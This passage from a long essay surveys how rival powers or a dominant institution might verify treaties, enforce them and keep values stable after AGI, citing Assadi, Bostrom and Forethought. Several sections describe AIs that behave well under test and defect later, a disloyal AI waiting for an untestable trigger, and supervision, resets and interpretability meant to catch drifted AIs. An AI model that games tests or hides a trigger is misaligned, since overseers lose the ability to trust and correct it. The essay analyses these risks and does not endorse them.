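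The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The case is therefore strong evidence against treaties that rely on promises and spies, but weaker evidence against a treaty with on-site inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention later gave its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, which could not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

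### Deposits and other penalties

Detecting violations achieves little if they have no consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify how to respond to a violation, and existing treaties are often weak on this point. Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012), in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, point out that a country could ignore the penalties in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. They propose that each country pay a large deposit when it ratifies a climate treaty, and add to it each year until its commitments take effect. The country would get the deposit back if it met its target and lose some or all of it otherwise. The deposit should be at least as large as the cost of complying. Assadi suggests that peace treaties could use the same method.

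A limit on growth would need much larger deposits. The power in the earlier example can grow at 8% a year but has agreed to a cap of 5%. If it secretly grows at full speed for t years, its excess is e^(0.03t) − 1 times what it would have had by complying. The deposit must at least match that excess.

| Years before anyone detects the cheating | Deposit needed, as a share of what the power would own by complying |
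|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 23 | 100% |
| 50 | 348% |

After about 23 years, the gain from cheating exceeds everything the power would have owned by complying, so no deposit could be large enough. If the gap in growth rates were 30 percentage points instead of three, which is conceivable in an economy run by AI, this would happen in just over two years. Deposits could therefore work only if cheating were detected quickly.

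They also depend on a custodian that the depositor can't rob. Assadi notes that decentralised cryptographic escrow services already exist, mostly for ransomware and other crimes, and might become robust enough for states. Such a service could hold digital money but not a launch site or a power station. A power that no longer needed to trade might not care about losing the money. Under this scheme, nobody has to read an AI's goals from its weights unless the custodian is itself an AI.

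States that expect to break a rule tend to oppose strong penalties for breaking it. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* concludes that strong enforcement is not politically feasible if all the main emitters have to accept it. It recommends starting with a coalition of willing countries and using sanctions or rewards to bring in the rest. This approach would help little in a settlement between two rival powers, because leaving out either one would let the competition continue.

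Another penalty would act directly on the chips. Ansari describes chips that slow down or stop unless regulators regularly renew their licences, perhaps with the approval of several governments. By withholding renewal, regulators could deprive a violator of much of its AI workforce at once. But a power that learned to make its own unrestricted chips would escape the penalty, and a fast-growing power is the most likely to learn how to make them.

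### Proofs that keep secrets

Governments will resist inspections that expose their weapons or their best models, but cryptography might reduce this problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that states might one day use such proofs to share only the facts that matter for a bargain. The United States, for example, might prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing where they are.

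For AI, the closest equivalent is a proof of training. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals and records the data used to train it between copies. An inspector repeats a few of the training steps and checks that the results match the saved copies. Ansari reports that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for large training runs, so the two sides would probably repeat the steps on a small cluster that both trust. No one has yet developed a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure.

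A proof of this kind can show that a developer used the agreed data and amount of computation. It doesn't require anyone to read the model's goals from its weights, so it also doesn't reveal what those goals are. The finished model might still do something that neither side intended.

Software that checks compliance without revealing secrets can also hide cheating. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers had to write code that looked correct but secretly misbehaved. In the contest's scenario, one country destroys nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty while another checks that they are real. To protect the warheads' design, a program compares their radiation measurements with those of a trusted object and reports only "yes" or "no". The winner, Linus Åkesson, explains in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016) that his 66-line program altered how much of the data it analysed, so an object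 with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which partnered with the organisers, warned in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that a program like this could let a state take credit for disarmament without disarming, and that there were no standards for writing or reviewing such code. The contest didn't measure how often inspectors miss a flaw, because the judges knew that each entry was supposed to have one. A stricter programming language might also have prevented this particular trick. Still, the contest shows that even a very short program can hide a flaw that looks like an innocent mistake.

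### Treaty bots and AGI-enforced treaties

Assadi discusses a more ambitious idea, which he credits to Bostrom and Shulman. Rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. If both sides trusted the robots, neither would have to trust the other to carry out a penalty. But each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. The less skilled side could design the robots itself and let its rival inspect them, but this works only if it can build robots that are capable enough.

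Treaty bots depend on both sides being able to tell what the bots will do, including in situations that rarely arise. Engineers could write a simple bot in ordinary code and inspect every line. But a bot that has to judge whether a factory breaks the spirit of a treaty would probably need a neural network, and its builders would then have to read its goals from its weights or infer them from tests.

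In a proposal for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that two countries could train an AGI to understand the text of a treaty and to aim to enforce it. They would also build all their military and police AIs and robots to obey the treaty, prevent violations, and defer to this AGI when the countries disputed its meaning. If a government decided to break the treaty, its own AIs and robots would refuse to help.

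Unlike a deposit, this design would still bind a power that outgrows its rival. If a power grows to ten times the size of its rival, the deposit it paid earlier may become trivial, and the rival can no longer punish it. But the larger power's own army and police grow with it, and they would still enforce the treaty. An AGI-enforced treaty could therefore solve a rising power's commitment problem.

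It also assumes the most about how well an AI's goals can be read. Each side would have to verify that every military and police AI in both countries was loyal to the treaty, and that neither country was hiding others. MacAskill says this should be possible in principle, given future advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Current methods are far from this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares them with the equipment that inspectors used under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, which told types of missile apart by the neutrons they emitted. Trained experts could check those measurements against an objective standard, but interpretability does not yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

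### Would advanced AIs coordinate almost perfectly?

Some writers think these difficulties will disappear once AGIs do the bargaining. An AGI could modify itself so that it had to keep a promise, then show the other side its code as proof. Assadi cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. If this is right, rival AIs could reach a settlement soon after they took over the negotiations, leaving little time for selection to change anything.

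Assadi is not convinced. He argues that if future AIs resemble today's neural networks on a much larger scale, their code may be no easier for them to understand or modify than our brains are for us. An AI that showed its weights to a rival would then prove which system was making a promise, but not that the system would keep the promise. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception. But he allows that such systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, since this would make cooperation easier.

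A rival that received a copy of an AI could also test it in millions of simulated situations, which nobody can do with a human head of state. Such tests might be convincing enough for many agreements, even if nobody could read the weights. They would be less convincing for a permanent treaty, because an AI that recognised the tests could behave well in them and break its promise later. Handing over a copy could also let the rival steal the AI's abilities or look for ways to fool it. AIs will probably be better than governments at making agreements, but the case for near-perfect coordination depends on transparency that nobody has yet achieved.

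### What is ready in late 2026

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, and found that the ones that an international treaty would need most are also the least developed:

| Tool | Purpose | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | See which chips are present | Usable now |
| Coarse power monitoring | Detect large computing sites | Usable now |
| Location checks by software | Show that chips have not moved | Near-term |
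| Chip registry | Record the owner of each chip | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Measure the computation done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show how a developer made a model | Needs research |
| Off-switches in chips | Stop chips that have no valid licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs by cryptographic key | Let each party veto a large run | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about four years later. Even if the companies started now, such a system would not be ready until 2032 to 2034. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries and become harder to control.

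Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the long run because they could outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they found. But they expect that states could get around both the chip-based methods and the external sensors until research has advanced considerably. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests first using some of these methods to enforce American export controls, to gain experience with them.

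Diplomacy is less advanced than the research. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that they planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected the competition to continue.

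In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. A few days later, the head of the UN urged countries to set up AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

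None of these commitments limits chips, training runs or economic growth, and none provides for inspectors. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari notes that regulators rely on the developers' own figures.

### From a pause to a permanent limit

A treaty that paused the most dangerous AI development for some years seems achievable with tools that exist or are close. Inspectors would mainly have to find large concentrations of chips, and a small violation would not necessarily matter. But their task would get harder each year. If the computation needed for a dangerous system halved annually, a project that took 100,000 chips at the start would take 10,000 after about 3.3 years and 1,000 after 6.6. By then, satellites could no longer find it. Restrictions on research could slow this decline, but they are the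 hardest part of the treaty to verify.

A treaty to halt the selection of values would have to restrain growth. Inspectors would need to measure factories, robots and energy as well as chips, eventually including those in space. Their measurements would have to be very accurate, because if one of two equal powers secretly grew a tenth of a percentage point faster each year, it would hold 90% of their combined resources after about 2,200 years. Statisticians often revise national growth figures by more than a tenth of a point.

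The treaty would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving a ten-year pause, but only a 1% chance of lasting 460 years, the time selection takes in the earlier example of a one-point growth advantage. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the annual risk would have to be about one in 4,400.

If the treaty collapsed, the powers might negotiate again. The annual risk of collapse might also fall if AGIs came to enforce the treaty. A temporary agreement could give researchers time to develop the interpretability methods that AGI enforcement would require, but the powers would have to conclude the permanent treaty before one of them became strong enough to do without it.

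## Could strong defences do the work of a victor or a treaty?

A strong defensive advantage would require neither a victor nor inspectors. If conquest were prohibitively expensive, a state could spend half its income on festivals without losing territory to its neighbours, even if they had not agreed to restrain themselves. Scholars of international relations call this condition defence dominance, meaning that holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it.

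Assadi thinks that hunter-gatherers on remote islands once had something like strong defences. The farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere couldn't sail to the most isolated islands until the early modern period. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean therefore didn't have to compete with farmers, and some Andamanese still live much as their distant ancestors did. But the sea protected them only until other people built better ships.

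Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone found a way around them. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks a future advantage could be permanent because invention may come to an end. At technological maturity, when a civilisation has made essentially every possible discovery, nobody could surprise a defender with a new weapon. If defence kept its advantage until then and still had it at that point, even fairly weak powers could hold their territory indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that this could happen once civilisation has spread across many star systems.

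### Keeping territory but losing share

Perfect defences would protect a power from being outcompeted only in the first of Bostrom's two senses, which is losing its holdings and dying out. Suppose a power holds 500 of the first 1,000 star systems that anyone settles, and then stops expanding. Its rivals settle the rest of the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars. The power still has all 500 systems, but its share has fallen from a half to about one in 500 million.

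A power that could be satisfied with limited resources might not mind, but one that hoped to see the galaxy full of happy lives has lost nearly everything it wanted, even though nobody attacked it.

Real defences would also be imperfect, so a power whose share of resources kept falling could eventually be at risk of losing its territory. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, guesses in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that a defender could hold a star system with a fifth of the resources that an attacker commits, or perhaps a twentieth. Suppose two powers start out equal and one grows a percentage point a year more slowly. It would have a fifth of its rival's resources after about 161 years and a twentieth after about 300. If the gap were ten points, those times would be about 16 and 30 years.

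The rival might still not attack. If it has to use five times as many resources as the defender, it could win the war but use up more than it gains, and expanding to unclaimed stars would usually take fewer resources.

### A short race with few generations

If defence were stronger than attack, selection on territory would continue only at the frontier, and only until everything within reach had an owner. After that, a star could change hands only if its owner sold it or gave it away. Shares of the remaining fuel could still shift, because a power that burned its stars slowly would have more left later.

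How much selection could take place before the frontier closes? In Hanson's model of a colonisation race, selection works through many generations of colonies, each launching the next. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe an expansion with hardly any generations. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn it into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and power more mining. They assume that processing material into working collectors takes five years. Mining speeds up as collectors are added, so Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the digging in the last four.

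Electromagnetic launchers or lasers would then send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a rocket to slow down on arrival and a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from local materials. At the highest speed, dust would destroy most of the probes, so Armstrong and Sandberg plan for 40 per galaxy. The launch times below apply if the collectors' whole output goes into the project.

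| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 500-tonne replicator comes from a cautious 1980 engineering design. The 30-gram one is a guess based on nature, where an acorn of about a gram can grow into a tree. Nobody knows how to build a replicator that small, so the six-hour figure depends on very advanced technology. But even the 500-tonne version takes very little time compared with the journey.

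Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that two or three rounds of copying would be enough to reach nearly every star. This leaves much less room for the gradual selection among colonies that Hanson describes. The values that spread would mostly come from whoever controlled the launchers and from the probes' instructions.

However, launching early doesn't guarantee a quick victory. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. A probe travelling at 80% of light speed would take 3.1 million years to get there, and one at 99% would take 2.5 million. The faster probe could leave almost 600,000 years later and still arrive first. To be sure of arriving first, whoever launches first must use nearly the fastest possible probes or prevent everyone else from launching.

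### The contest around the Sun

Blocking other launches would be easiest for a power that controlled most of the Sun's energy. Stone therefore expects the decisive contest to take place in the solar system, among builders of Dyson swarms, which are vast groups of solar collectors around a star. In one of Stone's examples, someone invests $500 million in collectors whose output goes into making more collectors. A rival who notices four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. Rivals could also put their collectors closer to the Sun, shading everyone else's.

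Stone guesses that competition on Earth will determine roughly 70% of the long-term future, competition in the solar system roughly 30%, and competition among the stars almost none of it. Davidson, in reply to the post, suspected that growth on Earth could produce a decisive advantage before space mattered. Strong defences between star systems might therefore come too late, because they can preserve a balance among several powers only if several powers reach the stars.

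Assadi is not sure that people would follow a plan like Shulman's, of expanding first and spreading happiness later, because they would have to give up consumption today for benefits in the very distant future.

### Dividing the stars

If powers can hold star systems forever, how they first divide those systems matters enormously. MacAskill considers three possible rules. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would keep that power. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A principled procedure could avoid both results, but if its principles were misguided, the mistake would also be permanent.

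If whoever claims resources in space first gets to keep them, a temporary lead in rockets might become permanent. The notes to a November podcast, Forethought (2026), suggest that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The speakers discuss whether the country could use this lead to keep rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

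An auction would reward the desire to expand as well as wealth. Suppose three powers bid for stars, and each receives a share in proportion to what it pays:

| Power's main concern | Share of world wealth | Part of its wealth it bids | Share of the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 60% | 10% | 22% |
| Both Earth and space | 30% | 40% | 44% |
| Expansion | 10% | 90% | 33% |

The expansionist power gets more than three times its share of wealth and keeps it forever, so a single round of value selection has permanent results. The first power may be content, since it kept most of its money for other purposes, but its descendants might wish it had bid more.

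A treaty could instead give every person an equal claim. But if digital minds counted as persons, they could copy themselves in enormous numbers just before the count. Negotiators would have to fix the numbers in advance, and powers would then argue about which date to use.

Auctions and treaties also need someone to stop the participants from taking stars. Strong defences could therefore make an agreement temporary, but they would not remove the need for one. Suppose the agreed probes leave at 99% of light speed. Over the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way, a probe launched later could make up at most about 1,000 years. The parties would have to keep the agreement for about that long, plus the time the settlers needed to build their defences. A treaty with a 1% annual risk of collapse would almost certainly fail before then.

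### Does space favour the defender?

Distance is the main reason to think strong defences could take the place of a victor or a treaty. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and must wait another century after a strike lands to learn whether it worked. Stone adds that a cloud of debris around a star system could absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest, and that the defender could move or rebuild its collectors using nearby energy and materials. To profit from the war, the attacker must also occupy the system, which means sending more spacecraft than the defender can build there.

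New settlements would be much easier to take. Stone thinks conflict favours the attacker for perhaps the first 20 years after arrival, before the settlers have built a basic Dyson swarm. A second expedition that arrived a few years after the first might therefore win. Attackers may also have the advantage near the Earth, where distances are short, satellites are fragile and there is little to hide behind.

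In 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, presented an analysis by Millidge of a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies whose inhabitants have reached the limits of technology. The short distance helps the attacker, but the analysis concludes that the attacker would still lose more than it gained. Each galaxy would probably remain with whoever reached it first. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections, including an error of ten orders of magnitude in calculating how laser light spreads. Its author thinks the main conclusion may still hold.

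Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win in space. He worries about arms races if they are wrong, especially against growth-maximising opponents who like building weapons for their own sake. One reader of his talk put the chance that defence would dominate at about 80%, but admitted that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they can't dodge.

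The expansion of the universe will eventually provide a perfect defence between groups of galaxies. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will carry them so far apart that nothing can travel from one to another. Powers within the same group could still reach one another.

Some dangers would get past any local defence. Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. If people settled a billion star systems and one in a million tried to cause such an event, there would be about 1,000 attempts. Physicists don't know whether vacuum decay is possible. If it is, independent powers would need some common authority to prevent it.

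### Other civilisations

Competition could also return from outside. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem arises again each time civilisations from different planets meet, but he leaves this aside to limit his paper's scope.

Nobody knows how likely such a meeting is. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. MacAskill thinks that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have around a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the cosmos. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping with three main quantities: how often galaxies produce spreading civilisations, how fast those civilisations travel, and when they first appear.

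Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in 388 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. If one galaxy in a billion had produced such a civilisation by then, we should expect only about 0.4 arrivals, so an empty sky would not be surprising. Yet at the same rate, about four of the 4.1 billion galaxies that humans could reach would have produced one. The empty sky is also weaker evidence against other civilisations than it seems, because humans might never have evolved in a region that someone else had already settled.

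A singleton that ruled everyone originating from Earth would have no authority over alien civilisations, and a single exchange of messages with them could take millions of years. Defences would still work, because they require no agreement with the other side. But they would protect only what humanity had already reached. If humanity had slowed its expansion to preserve what it valued, a faster civilisation might already hold most of the galaxies between them. Carlsmith expects that if humanity met fully developed power-maximisers, it would lose or be drawn into a wasteful arms race.

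## Would selection start again, or values change anyway, under the new order?

A singleton would have no outside rivals, but it would still contain firms, religions, political factions and AIs that copy themselves. Some of these would grow faster than others, and Lewontin's three conditions apply to them as they do to states. Values could also change without selection, because rulers change their minds and successors disagree with their predecessors.

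### Growth inside a peaceful world

Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards large families as a sign of divine blessing. Research published in 1953 found an average of nine children per woman. If everyone else had two children per couple, and all the Hutterites' children survived and kept the faith, the ratio of Hutterites to other people would grow 4.5-fold each generation. A group that began as one person in a million would make up half the population after a little over nine generations, or roughly 250 years. Real groups grow more slowly, because some children leave and families may get smaller, but this kind of selection can happen without a war.

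AIs and uploads could multiply much faster. If a program doubled its numbers every three days, one copy would become a billion in three months, given enough hardware. Bostrom notes that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy freely would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the resources they gained each year would grow only with the square of time, while the population grew exponentially.

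Ideas can spread at different rates too. A doctrine that requires its followers to recruit others will tend to gain followers faster than one that doesn't. Conversion is value drift rather than value selection, because no holder of power outgrows another. But it could undo the founders' plans as thoroughly as selection could.

### Preventing new types or changing what pays

A government could try to stop unwanted types from appearing, or it could change which types prosper. Bostrom thinks technology could prevent some unwanted types from appearing. Engineers could encrypt the control software of self-copying machines, so that a random change would almost certainly break a machine instead of giving it new behaviour. A computer could compare each copied upload with the original several times before anyone ran it. Parents could screen embryos for mutations, or use cloning to avoid reshuffling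 genes.

These methods catch only copying errors, not the new aims that come from learning or new abilities. To prevent those as well, a society might have to ban personal experiments and enhancements and freeze its organisation. Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself, and it would still contain the people who already want to multiply without limit. He therefore gives prevention a supporting role, for cases where the danger is clear and prevention is ethical and takes few resources. One example is a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

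His main remedy is to change what makes a type grow. In his scenario, uploads outsource their thinking to specialised modules. Under a ban on outsourcing, many jobs would be done less well, because the modules do them better than whole minds do. A tax on outsourcing, combined with a subsidy for the kinds of mind that people value, would limit it to the jobs where it brings the greatest returns.

The replicator equation shows how large such a tax would have to be. Suppose a type that grows at 8% a year holds a fifth of all resources, and everyone else grows at 5%. If the government takes 2.4% of the fast type's resources each year, it can pay everyone else a subsidy worth 0.6% of theirs, and both groups then grow at the average rate of 5.6%. If it waits until the fast type holds four-fifths of all resources, a tax of 0.6% is enough, but the others keep only a fifth.

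The fast growers would have good reason to disguise themselves or lobby against the tax, and they would have more money for this every year until it took effect. Bostrom therefore holds that a singleton's survival partly depends on its internal policy. The singleton might need separate tax codes for different types, limits on what some of them could own, and a ban on the most dangerous. He adds that it need not forbid novelty, because it could step in later if some development turned out badly. It would have to detect the problem quickly, since a type that doubled every three days could go from a thousandth of the population to half in a month.

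### Storing a set of values

Taxes and bans work only while the government still wants to impose them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed account of how a government might keep wanting to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss what they call a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep it. They argue that AGI would make it feasible for such an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, but they do not argue that anyone will build one.

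The founders of the new order would begin by recording their goals in more detail than any written constitution can hold. They could store a whole mind, either an upload of a person or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with them. Later generations could then start up the stored mind and question it about developments such as new technologies, which nobody can do with the writers of the Bible.

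A stored mind is a computer file, so error correction can protect it. The simplest method is to keep several copies of every bit and use the value that most copies share. One of Forethought's readers, Trammell, asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden calculated this from a reported failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. He assumed the computer would reset every bit to the majority value once a day.

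| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has about a 0.4% chance of having stayed correct |
| 3 | Probably a million errors or more in the petabyte |
| 5 | About a 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

An earthquake or a careless technician could still destroy a whole site. If the institution kept the file at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failure on any day, and replaced lost copies within a day, the file would have about a 99.96% chance of surviving for a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites would take 25 times the original storage, and somebody would have to keep supplying electricity and new hardware for all that time.

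Trammell wondered whether devoting 96% of storage to backups would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against rivals. He suggested that even a singleton might accept some risk of drift in return for ten times the usable capacity. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. He also thought that random errors might usually break a civilisation into squabbling factions instead of slowly corrupting its values. In that case, even a power that didn't care about drift would want to prevent these errors.

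### Keeping working AIs loyal

A stored mind can stay the same forever, but an AI that runs an economy has to learn, and learning might change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions. The institution could frequently reset any AI whose job requires little memory. An AI that needed years of experience would work under supervisors that had seen less of the same material and could block dangerous actions. To cancel out random drift, several AIs with slightly different histories could vote on a decision.

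For the hardest decisions, the institution would start up fresh copies of the original mind. These copies would have had no time to drift, but they would still have to learn about the situation, and how they learned about it could affect their judgement. The institution could therefore give each copy the evidence in a different order and have the copies discuss the case, to check whether the order, which should be irrelevant, was influencing their verdicts.

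Most working AIs could aim to do what a central group of interpreters would recommend, without needing to understand the founders' values in full. Supervisors would then check that each AI knew roughly what the interpreters would recommend and was trying to do it, which is easier than checking a complicated set of values in every AI.

Supervisors would also test the AIs in simulated crises and examine their internal computations. Some situations are impossible to simulate but easy to recognise. For example, a disloyal AI could behave well until someone showed it the factors of a very large number, which nobody today can find but a computer can check at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising AIs closely whenever they receive a kind of input that nobody could have tested, and using tools that read the AIs' goals directly. They think such tools are more likely than not to become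 good enough for an institution that chooses its AIs partly because they are easy to read.

The precautions would leave little variation for selection to act on, since almost every AI would be close to a tested original. But if AIs can suffer or have interests of their own, constantly resetting and interrogating them could be a moral catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think it may be possible to design AIs that such treatment does not harm.

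### Preventing revolt

Past governments have needed soldiers, police and officials, and many governments fell when these people changed sides. If loyal AIs did every job that a dominant institution depended on, including energy and weapons production, nobody could bring it down by refusing to work, and opponents would have to attack it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could assign an AI to watch every person if necessary.

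They estimate that $10 an hour in 2022 rented at least about as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about seven times the world's output. If the price fell 1,000-fold, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's output. The price of computation has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so a 1,000-fold fall could take 12 to 39 years, or less if AGI sped up progress.

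Less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could prevent revolution and still allow elections. It might have to ban AIs more capable than its own, which would be harder to watch because the watchers might not understand their actions. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about computer security, because a single hack could do more damage in a world with centralised power.

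They consider the arguments about storage and about preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that anyone can give AIs the intended goals and stop those goals from drifting, because they cannot list every possible cause of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid most causes of drift by stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. Besides aliens, the exceptions to this stability are the exhaustion of usable energy and an unforeseen event that changes the whole universe.

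### When learning changes the goals

Finnveden agreed with a reader that if an AI kept its goals in a separate file, error correction alone could preserve them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AGI's values might be too. Goals also depend on concepts that can shift. For example, an AI ordered to protect every person might have to decide how many people there are after two uploads merge.

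A commenter on *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an online discussion, objects that people attribute a "magical quality" to error-correcting code when they expect it to keep a whole AI system faithful to its goals. The code can restore a bit that flipped by accident, but it can't detect whether an AI has drawn the wrong lesson from experience. This is a good objection to relying on error correction alone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept it, which is why they propose resets, votes and supervisors.

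Wei Dai, who had also questioned Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, identified a problem that those precautions would not prevent. Suppose a civilisation has committed itself to creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new computer design would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so they adopt the design and fill the universe with something nobody intended. Fresh copies of the original mind would have the same flaw and approve the change, as would a majority of the AIs in a vote. The same weakness affects what Bostrom calls a safety pact, in which people who alter their own minds first authorise a trusted copy of themselves to reverse the change.

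Finnveden replied that a civilisation could avoid such arguments by being "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would do anything resembling philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could separate technology from philosophy so neatly, because people often have to answer philosophical questions to decide how to use a new technology safely. He also thought that how much stability would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was feasible, since few people would want it if the only reliable method gave up 99% of the future's potential value.

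Finnveden was more hopeful about civilisations that keep thinking. He guessed that they would usually correct their mistakes if they had plenty of time, stayed open-minded and had many different people and AIs review each argument. That seems plausible for mistakes that only some of the reviewers make, but reviewers who all descend from the same few stored minds may share the same mistakes.

### Supervising distant settlements

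An institution can tolerate some drift if it corrects the drift quickly enough. Suppose that each year a fraction u of its resources passes to AIs whose goals have drifted. These AIs grow faster than the loyal ones by s a year, and inspectors find and reset a fraction c of them annually. If c is larger than s, the drifted AIs' share of resources settles at about

u/(c − s)

With u at one in a million, s at 10% and c at 20%, drifted AIs hold about one part in 100,000 of all resources. If the inspectors reset only 5% of them a year, the drifted AIs grow faster than they are corrected, and they hold a tenth of all resources after about 175 years and eventually half. Slow inspection can therefore be much more dangerous than a slightly higher rate of drift.

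Distance makes inspection slow. If values in a settlement 100 light-years away began to drift, the news would take a century to reach home, and a response would take at least another century to arrive. Over 200 years, an advantage of ten percentage points a year would let the drifted AIs grow nearly 500 million times as much as loyal ones, if they had room. So inspectors would have to live in the settlements, where their values might drift too.

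Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all settlers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require them to pass the same desire on to everyone they created, and to check for it more strictly as technology improved. The singleton could also postpone large-scale settlement until it knew how to do this. It would lose little by waiting, unless another civilisation was on its way, because it would have no rivals to take territory in the meantime.

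Finnveden and colleagues think each expedition could carry its own perfect record of the founders' values. Settlements that met again after a long separation could resolve their differences by a procedure agreed in advance. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could also stay within a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages take a few years. It would then have to prevent anyone from leaving to claim the rest of the galaxy.

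### Drift and decay without competitors

Hanson's worry is almost the opposite of Bostrom's. He thinks competition keeps societies functional, so a government that suppressed it might let harmful customs spread, a process he calls cultural drift. In the past, a society whose customs did it serious damage tended to lose ground to its neighbours. He thinks this check is now weak, because hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then largely into a single elite culture, and because wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may have been a big reason societies competed in the past, and that stronger government would allow cultures to drift further into dysfunction.

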